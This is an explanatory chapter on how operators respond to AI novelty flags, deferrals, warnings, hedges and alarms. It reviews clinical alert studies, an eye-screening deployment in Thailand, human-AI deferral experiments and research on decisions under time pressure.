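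Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false, close to the sensitive detector's 86%. Few of the true alarms called for treatment. Monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Apart from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 of these alarms marked an episode that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines may call for drugs, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

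Alarm fatigue is the desensitisation of staff who hear many false or irrelevant alarms. American health officials cited it as a factor in a patient's death that became public in 2010. Nurses on the unit could not recall hearing the patient's low heart rate alarms. But the San Francisco count did not measure how staff responded, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) says the exact relation between the number of alarms and fatigue is unknown.

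The evidence is better for alerts in medical record software, because the software records whether clinicians follow or override them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system whose software interrupted staff 53,106 times a month. The interruptions took about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each, which leaves little time for thought. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports,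 so it can't show that the number of alerts was the cause.

A clinician who overrides an alert may still act on it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert worked much as a novelty flag should, although selecting a reason doesn't prove that they followed through.

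Overrides can also reflect what the clinician already knows. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such a drug, but only 4% when there was no record. In emergency care they overrode 3 of 75, perhaps because few patients there had taken the drug before or because another painkiller was easy to prescribe. Busy staff therefore seem able to heed an alert that is new to them and easy to act on.

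### Rejected photographs in Thailand

A false alarm may burden somebody other than the operator, as it did when Google tested an eye-screening model in Thailand. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose assessment could take ten weeks. The model could assess them within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

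The model's developers trained it on high-quality pictures and designed it to reject poor ones rather than give an unreliable result. In the clinics, nurses often worked in bad light and screened dozens of patients an hour. The model rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures.

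Rejecting a picture too dark to read is reasonable, because the dark area might hide disease, but rejections can send many patients for a second visit. If the ministry had met its goal with this system and a fifth of the patients had needed to return, that would have meant 540,000 extra visits a year, or 2,700 for each retinal specialist. A threshold that looked cautious in the laboratory would have used up the specialists' time that the model was meant to save.

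The team's solution was to change what happened after a rejection. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected pictures together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This lowered c in the flagging rule without changing the detector. Lowering c may often be easier than building a better detector.

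Accuracy figures don't measure such burdens. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a trial of the approach at nine Thai primary care sites, reports 94.7% accuracy among 7,651 patients. It also reports that 31.5% of patients needed referral, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable pictures.

### Ways to reduce the load

Graded alarms interrupt more forcefully when the evidence is stronger or the problem is more serious. A Shanghai eye and ear hospital uses three grades in software that checks prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

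| Grade | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 97% |

The 97% is unsurprising, because the software blocked those prescriptions until the doctor changed them. The 1% is more informative, because it means that 42% of the flags changed almost nothing, although doctors may have been right to carry on after reading some of the reminders. The grades also covered different kinds of problem, so the table doesn't show how doctors would have responded to the same problem at a different grade.

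More flags did not always mean a weaker response. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists revised the rule on children's doses of a nasal spray, and flags about its dose rose from a handful a month to thousands. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped also rose, from 22% in March to 40% in May, before falling to 33% by December. Over the year, doctors withheld 85% of the prescriptions flagged for the spray's dose. A wrong dose is simple to correct, whereas a novelty flag rarely comes with such a clear remedy.

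Grading novelty flags by score makes sense only if flags with higher scores are more often right. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) offers some evidence that they are. The study's software searched heart surgery patients' records for treatment decisions that were unusual given the patient's condition, such as a missing test that doctors would normally order. Panels of three doctors judged 121 of 222 alerts useful. The share judged useful rose from 19% at the lowest scores to 72% at the highest.

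This study comes closer to testing a novelty flag than most alarm research does, because its software looked for statistical anomalies rather than known dangers. But the software flagged unusual decisions rather than unusual patients, and the researchers picked the alerts from among the strongest. The scores ranked a useful alert above a useless one only 64% of the time, so a grade based on them would often be wrong.

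Grouping repeated flags is a safer way to reduce their number. One patient in the San Francisco study produced 45% of the rhythm alarms that the nurse scientists checked, because the heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads. Another, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding the alarm for that condition only when it starts or stops. Similarly, a patient who is unfamiliar to the AI stays unfamiliar from hour to hour, so one flag is enough unless something changes.

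Grouping flags from different people could even add information. A dispatcher can learn more from twelve odd calls grouped by street than from twelve separate flags, provided that the software shows how many calls there are and doesn't hide a thirteenth call about something else in the group.

A status display, such as a coloured mark beside the recommendation, does not interrupt anyone. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) suggests that showing some drug alerts only on request may reduce overload. However, an operator who suspects nothing has little reason to look. Interruptions can work. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), the share of patients with sinus infections who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a previously silent alert began to interrupt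 prescribers. They typically took seven seconds to acknowledge it.

The flagging rule helps with choosing between a quiet mark and an interruption. If a quiet mark takes a tenth as much attention but operators notice it a tenth as often, c and b both fall to a tenth and the threshold stays the same. A quiet mark is better only if it reduces the attention used by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit. It probably suits weak evidence that an operator with a spare moment might follow up, and an interruption suits strong evidence about a decision that can't wait.

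Developers could also restrict flags to cases where the operator might decide differently. If the triage tool already recommends the most urgent level, an unfamiliar patient will be seen at once with or without a flag. If this is true of 60% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar patients flagged, the sensitive detector's 58 flags would fall to 23. Of these, 14% would still be true, but each true flag would be more likely to change the operator's decision.

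It is hard to know in advance which decisions a flag could change. Fast treatment is not enough for a patient contaminated with a chemical, because staff may have to protect themselves first. Another remedy that hospitals have tried at single sites is software that learns which alerts each clinician tends to dismiss. It seems a poor fit for novelty flags, because it would learn from a long run of false flags and might then suppress the rare true one.

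### Whether flags can be rare and accurate enough

Detectors can probably give operators flags that are rare and accurate enough to heed for gross faults, such as wrong units, a failed sensor or the wrong kind of image. They can separate these from ordinary inputs so well that false flags need not outnumber true ones. This is much less likely for subtle novelty. In the image tests described earlier, detectors that flagged 5% of familiar cases missed between a fifth and a half of several kinds of unfamiliar ones. Flagging only 0.5% of familiar cases would make them miss more. A hospital that wanted to catch rare diseases this way would have to accept either mostly false flags or many missed patients.

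It is less certain how many false flags operators would tolerate. The experiment with students suggests that even alarms that are right more than half the time can do harm. The hospital studies suggest that clinicians respond well to some alerts and badly to others, depending on what the alert adds and how easy it is to act on. None of these studies tested novelty flags with working operators. Before showing staff any flags, a hospital could at least count them by running the detector in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but its output is hidden, for a quiet month and a busy one.

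## What operators do when the model says it does not know

Even when the triage tool's detector correctly identifies a patient as unfamiliar, the hospital still has to choose what the nurse sees. The tool could withhold its recommendation without comment, much as COMPOSER sends no alert for an indeterminate patient. It could defer, telling the nurse to decide without it. It could show "level 4" with a warning that the patient is unlike those in its training data. It could also mark every patient, with a warning on the unfamiliar ones and an endorsement, such as "familiar kind of case", on the rest.

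An empty box can't mislead the nurse about the level, but the nurse may not know why it is empty. A deferral explains why. A warning keeps any part of the recommendation that is still right, and an endorsement may stop the nurse from ignoring good advice.

Developers usually estimate the effect of deferral by simulation. They collect decisions that people made without AI and the model's predictions on the same cases, then calculate the accuracy of the two together:

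A = (1 − d) × A_model + d × A_person

Here d is the share of cases the model defers to people, A_model is its accuracy on the cases it keeps, and A_person is people's accuracy on the deferred cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, made this kind of calculation for wildlife photographs. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, while a system that always chose correctly between them would have reached 99.4%.

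The calculation assumes that people who receive a deferral decide as they would without the AI. Few researchers have tested this with real people, and the results don't support it.

### Whether people notice without a flag

A flag is less useful if operators already distrust the model on unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with two datasets of criminal defendants' records and one of short biographies. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or identified a person's profession. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others did not. For example, a model trained only on older defendants would be given younger ones.

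With the defendants, participants agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases and accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. They occasionally did slightly better than the model alone on those cases, but tended to do worse on familiar ones. With the biographies, participants agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases. Participants who could change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed found the help more useful, but their decisions didn't improve.

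*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes research by Domenico di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo suggesting that AI influences people most in rare circumstances, where both the people and the AI struggle. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, also studied how people rely on models under covariate shift.

How operators respond seems to depend on what they can judge for themselves. A nurse may well see that a patient is unusual, but a watch officer has no way of knowing which types of aircraft were in the training data.

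### Deferring on a photograph

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Movement triggers the cameras, but so do heat and wind, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A group of models gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. The system defers when the score falls in a range where the models are less reliable than a person. The team chose a range that covered about 1% of pictures.

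In the experiment, 198 online participants each judged 80 of the deferred pictures. The researchers picked the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with only the model's prediction and 20 with both.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
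| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The paper reports the figures for hidden predictions, and the others are calculated from its averages. The model had deferred on every picture, so the column for hidden predictions shows the effect of adding a note to tell participants that it had. They scored 3.5 percentage points higher with the note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a hard picture and concentrated more, but they call for timing data to find out why the note helped.

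Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. The same pictures tended to be hard for both people and the model. Without seeing a prediction, participants' accuracy was 66.3% on pictures the model got right, but only 50.5%, no better than guessing, on those it got wrong.

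Participants were also easier to sway when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with it by about 12 points when they had low confidence and 5 points when they had high confidence. Participants therefore tended to see wrong predictions when they had little judgment of their own to weigh against them.

On these pictures, hiding the prediction worked better than showing it with a note. But the predictions were designed to be right only half the time, so they carried no useful information on average. Operators would have more reason to look at the answer of a model that was still right in about 80% of unfamiliar cases.

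### Deferring on part of a diagnosis

Deferral had a worse effect in a hospital task. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians from nine US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are treated differently: pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. A patient can have any combination of these, so each case called for three decisions. A model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.

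Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed every score to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced any potentially harmful score with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few correct scores, about 11% of the total withheld, to imitate an imperfect detector.

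The results below cover only the decisions on which the model's score was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld, deferral announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments that wrong scores had caused, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

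The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The researchers tested each group against the decisions without AI but did not test the two groups against each other, so the 5-point advantage of deferring over showing a wrong score is also uncertain.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians interpreted a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the model shows a high score for pneumonia and a low one for obstructive lung disease but defers on heart failure. A clinician might prescribe antibiotics and consider the case dealt with.

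Explaining the message once before the task was apparently not enough, even though every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

Clinicians in both AI groups may have missed more treatments because they became less thorough as they went along. The patients without AI always came first, and no group treated all nine patients without it. But tiredness should have affected everyone, and the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work missed 13 points more treatments after a deferral than they had without AI, compared with 2 points more for the 78 who had used one.

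That difference suggests that people can learn what a deferral means, although the researchers did not test it for significance. The clinicians with experience of AI were also older, more often male and more often physicians, so something other than that experience could explain the difference.

Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, giving them an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. Bondi and colleagues thought that a sense of difficulty had made the participants in their own study more careful. The clinicians may have been more careful too, but they still missed treatments.

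### Why the two experiments disagree

Participants judging a photograph have only one question to answer, so when the model defers and shows no prediction, they must rely on the picture itself. For a patient with respiratory failure, the clinician has three questions to answer and may still see scores for the others when the model withholds one. The clinician can then act on the visible scores and overlook the missing one.

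The experiments also used different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared a deferral with silence from an AI that participants already knew about, while Jabbour and colleagues compared it with decisions clinicians made before they had encountered the AI. A deferral could therefore be better than silence but worse than having no AI, and the two results would not conflict.

Both experiments are evidence against the simulations' assumption that people ignore the AI whenever it withholds an answer. If that were true, the note about deferral would have made no difference in the photograph experiment, and clinicians would not have missed more treatments than before.

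A simulation that assumes clinicians are as accurate after a deferral as they are without AI may overstate overall accuracy only slightly. Suppose a tool defers on 10% of treatment decisions and clinicians get 90% of the others right. If they are right about 62% of the deferred decisions, as they were without AI, overall accuracy is 87.2%. If they are right about 55%, as they were after a deferral, it is 86.5%. A developer might ignore that difference, but among patients who needed a treatment on which the tool deferred, the share who didn't get it would rise from 31% to 42%.

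Designers could try to model people's responses instead of ignoring them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) offer a framework for designing recommendations and tried it in a simulated hiring task. The framework covers cases where the algorithm gives no recommendation.

A triage tool that recommends a single level is more like the photograph task, while a language model that drafts an intelligence summary under a dozen headings is more like the hospital task, because a reader could easily overlook the one heading it left blank. One remedy would be to make the analyst enter something under each blank heading before continuing, but neither experiment tried this.

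### Showing a number with a warning

Withholding a prediction also discards whatever is right about it. If the prediction is a number, the operator can adjust it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, examines how people make these adjustments when some cases resemble the training data and others don't.

Ideally, people would correct the model more on unfamiliar cases, where its errors are larger. The researchers expected people's corrections on familiar and unfamiliar cases to be too similar. Suppose a model's forecast of emergency calls is 5 too low on an ordinary night and 35 too low on the night of a flood. If a planner adds 20 to every forecast, the result will be 15 too high on the ordinary night and 15 too low on the night of the flood.

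In an online experiment, participants who faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who faced only one kind. People can apparently learn a suitable correction for either kind, but have trouble switching between the two.

In a second experiment, a warning appeared when a case's details were unlike those in the training data. The warning reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%. A message endorsing familiar cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data.

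This is the most direct evidence that a novelty flag can improve decisions, because the message was about novelty. In the two deferral experiments, Bondi and colleagues instead withheld answers based on the model's score, and Jabbour and colleagues based on their knowledge of which answers were wrong. But the novelty warnings depended on the values of a case's features, which software can check exactly, so the result may not extend to novelty that is harder to detect, such as a rare disease.

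The result also applies to a task in which people can adjust a number, whereas the watch officer can't adjust the label "hostile" by 20%. A warning on that label gives the officer a reason to doubt it but doesn't indicate what should replace it.

### Endorsing familiar cases

Adding endorsements to the warnings raised the improvement from 35% to 49%, even though an endorsement adds no information if every unfamiliar case already gets a warning. Participants had apparently not fully inferred from the absence of a warning that a case was familiar.

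Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found support in three other tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They gave people descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of cases. Across studies with 225 participants, the descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people catch more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

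A serious drawback of endorsements is that they turn missed cases into false assurances. The strict detector in the earlier example examines 1,000 patients and catches 5 of the 10 unfamiliar ones. If every unflagged patient gets an endorsement, about 990 patients will have one, and 5 of those endorsements will be wrong. Nurses would find endorsements right 99.5% of the time and have good reason to trust them, even though half of the unfamiliar patients would be wrongly endorsed.

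People are likely to examine an endorsed case less closely. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This saves time on routine cases, but for the 5 patients with a false endorsement it removes the scrutiny that might have revealed the mistake.

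An endorsement therefore suits a detector that misses few cases, or decisions where a miss does little harm. A hospital could also limit the endorsement to what the software can verify, such as "all readings within the usual range", rather than "familiar patient", which is only the detector's estimate.

### Naming what is unusual

A message can also identify the strange features for the operator. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. In one experiment, 800 participants priced two apartments with odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it unreasonably high.

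Half of the participants saw a message in red pointing out the "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. In each half, some participants had a "clear" model, whose workings they could see, and others had a "black box", which showed only the price it predicted.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Operators could miss a novelty flag for the same reason if the screen is already full of explanations. A flag that names the unusual feature at least shows them where to look. For example, if it points out that an apartment has three bathrooms, someone who knows about apartments can judge how that affects the price.

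A range check can easily produce a message that names the unfamiliar feature. A distance in a network's internal representation can't do so directly, because the numbers in that representation don't correspond to features a person would recognise. A watch officer might get "radar emissions outside the known range" from the range check and "unfamiliar aircraft" from the distance measure, and only the first message suggests what to check.

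### Hedges on the right and wrong cases

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, and people respond to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picks. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 adults in Britain, who judged whether the AI had placed the right piece and chose whether to accept the move.

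Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages. In most versions, the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, and in some they also added a hedge (a phrase expressing uncertainty).

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% |
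| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description of the piece helped because they could compare it with the instruction. The researchers also used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. These hedges cut the acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, with little reduction in the acceptance of right ones.

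A real system has no such answers. When hedges were based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, many were attached to right moves, because that estimate barely differed between right and wrong moves. Only 36% of the moves in this part of the study were right. For every 100 moves, these hedges led people to reject about 7 more right moves than the description alone did, but only about 4 more wrong ones. These numbers are uncertain because each group had only about 42 people, but participants clearly didn't ignore the badly placed hedges.

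Jabbour and colleagues withheld every wrong score and only a few right ones. Most detectors are far less accurate, so a hospital should expect deferral to help its clinicians less than it helped those in the study. Its clinicians would also lose good advice whenever the tool withheld a correct score.

A system can give a figure for each case instead of a hedge. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone's income was above $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and used it to group similar people. For each new person, some participants saw the AI's accuracy on that person's group, for example 82.5%, while others saw an ordinary confidence score.

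People working alone were right 78% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's answer were right 79% of the time. Accuracy was 81.5% with the figure for similar people and 82.5% with the confidence score, both significantly better than working alone. The figure for similar people, though the more elaborate method, was no better than the confidence score at improving accuracy.

The researchers deliberately made the figures misleading for half of the AI's errors. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, participants who saw either kind of figure followed fewer wrong answers when the figure was low, but followed more when it was high. As with the hedges, participants acted on the figure whether or not it was right. Like the students in the alarm experiment, they learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

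*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) found a similar benefit when 201 people identified plants and animals from a list of labels that an AI suggested. Showing the probability of each label raised accuracy from 52% to 57% without making people more confident. But the AI's first suggestion was right 59% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better, on average, by always choosing it.

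That comparison matters for accuracy and confidence figures in general. They can help people stop second-guessing a model that is better than they are, but that does not mean they help people catch its mistakes on an unfamiliar case. Accuracy on "similar people" is also calculated from past results for such people, so it cannot be calculated for a patient who resembles nobody in the data.

### Warning people in advance

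A general warning needs no detector, since a hospital can tell staff that its tool makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of invented tissue samples by their main colour. An AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, always for the same mix of colours. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the advice was wrong, some read that 80% was correct, and the rest read neither.

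Students who saw no accuracy or error figure followed the bad advice more as the task went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" followed it at a steady rate. By the second half of the assisted samples, the difference between these groups was significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. But students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct", so the benefit may have come from giving any figure.

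The students without a figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but had still followed its bad advice. Knowing roughly how often a model is wrong evidently doesn't tell people when to doubt it. In a later experiment, people who received AI advice and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

General warnings can also make people reject good advice. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an attempt to teach people when to rely on an AI by having them debug it, which meant examining its performance critically. Participants relied on the AI less afterwards instead of relying on it more selectively. The paper suggests this may have happened because they saw the AI's weaknesses early.

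A general warning might still help operators understand a flag. The clinicians who had used decision support before seemed to handle deferrals better, and practice cases could show others that a withheld score leaves the question open. But this training would have to include cases where the model is right, or it could teach people to ignore the model altogether.

### Experts, volunteers and time

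The 259 clinicians are the only large group of working experts in these tests of deferrals, warnings and hedges, and 95% of them practised hospital medicine. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they learned that the model had deferred, although the other messages affected them differently than they did the volunteers. Most of the remaining participants were students or people recruited online, who had little reason to know the task well.

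Experts may trust AI too little to begin with. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two can rest on the same evidence. Such experts might gain more from an endorsement of the AI's prediction than from a warning about it, because a warning could make them more likely to ignore the AI.

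None of these tasks involved time pressure. The clinicians' pace was brisk, with nine cases in a survey of about 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per patient. But they could stop at any time and return later, and no real patient was waiting for their decision.

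## Whether a flag helps when there is little time

The experiments on deferrals and warnings had no deadlines, but dispatchers and watch officers have deadlines to meet. A flag that improves decisions made without time pressure could be useless, or even harmful, if the operator can't finish responding to it in time.

### Where the time goes

Responding to a novelty flag takes five steps. The operator has to notice the flag, understand it, rebuild a picture of the situation without relying on the model's answer, choose what to do, and do it. If B is the time budget and t₁ to t₅ are the times for the five steps, the time left over is

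slack = B − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)

The times in the table below are illustrative. The dispatcher has 30 seconds to decide whether to transfer a caller to the nurse line. The emergency planner has 30 minutes to approve a language model's plan for evacuating a flooded care home.

| Step | Dispatcher | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the flag | 2 s | 1 min |
| Understand it | 4 s | 2 min |
| Rebuild the picture | 40 s | 12 min |
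| Choose | 5 s | 5 min |
| Act | 5 s | 5 min |
| Total | 56 s | 25 min |
| Slack | −26 s | 5 min |

The dispatcher can't complete all five steps. Noticing the flag, understanding it and acting take 11 seconds, which leaves 19 seconds, perhaps enough for one question to the caller. After that, the dispatcher needs a default action chosen beforehand. The planner has time to ring the care home and check the river level, but wouldn't if the flag came ten minutes later.

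### Drivers taking over from automation

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers respond in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation beyond their limits, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases that it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for them.

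Drivers can begin to steer before they understand what is happening. Many studies give them 7 seconds to take over, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers with that much time have poor awareness of the situation. In the studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time came after the driver had started to respond.

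The number of seconds measured for drivers doesn't transfer to other operators. A triage nurse may need longer than a driver, who looks up at a road and uses a practised skill, because the nurse may have to collect facts that aren't on any screen. A dispatcher may need less time because they are already talking to the caller, while the driver may have been watching a film. Even among drivers, times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. Other operators probably also make a first response before they understand the situation, and the slowest of them probably need far more time than the average.

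Drivers may also mistake a very early signal for a false alarm. A nurse might do the same with an early flag on a patient who looks ordinary, so the flag needs to include a reason.

### Advice under a countdown

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how a countdown changes people's use of AI advice. In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 and a correct but inferior one scored 0.5. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could continue after it ended.

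| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With the timer, people working alone scored 0.15 lower on average, while those with advice scored only 0.03 lower. Advice therefore helped more under time pressure, but people who saw it at the start also followed poor advice more often. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a recommendation acts as an anchor, or starting point, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting from it too soon.

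Asking participants to answer before seeing the advice reduced this problem but added 14 seconds per timed puzzle. In an exploratory analysis, people prone to following poor advice scored about 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice at the start. A system could use a novelty flag to hide the model's answer until the operator has given one, so that only flagged cases take longer. The experiment didn't test this, and its puzzles displayed all the information needed to solve them, unlike real emergencies.

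In an earlier experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they stayed fast once it was removed. If hospital staff behave similarly, they may not return to careful checking in a quiet hour after a rush.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Following a model can be a reasonable choice for a busy person even when the model is less accurate. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model of the decision. A person who weighs costs and benefits accepts the AI's answer when

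P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of working the case out alone, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose a nurse working without the model would be right 70% of the time, and the effort of checking matters a fifth as much as whether the answer is right. The nurse then accepts the model's answer whenever it seems at least 50% likely to be right. A flag that lowers this estimate from 90% to 60% doesn't change what the nurse does. On a quiet night, when the effort matters only a twentieth as much as whether the answer is right, the threshold is 65%, so the nurse checks after the same flag. A nurse in a busy department therefore needs a stronger warning before checking.

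Holstein and colleagues then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and a label for its confidence, from very low to very high. One group earned money only for correct answers. A second group also earned a bonus for classifying a photograph correctly without accepting the AI's answer, but only when the AI's confidence was low. A third group could earn a smaller bonus for doing this on any photograph.

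The first group accepted the AI's answer 51% of the time and the second 20%. Accuracy was 64.3% in the first group and 65.3% in the second. The paper reports this difference in accuracy as highly significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. On photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy was 50% in the first group and 57% in the second. This difference is more promising but also uncertain.

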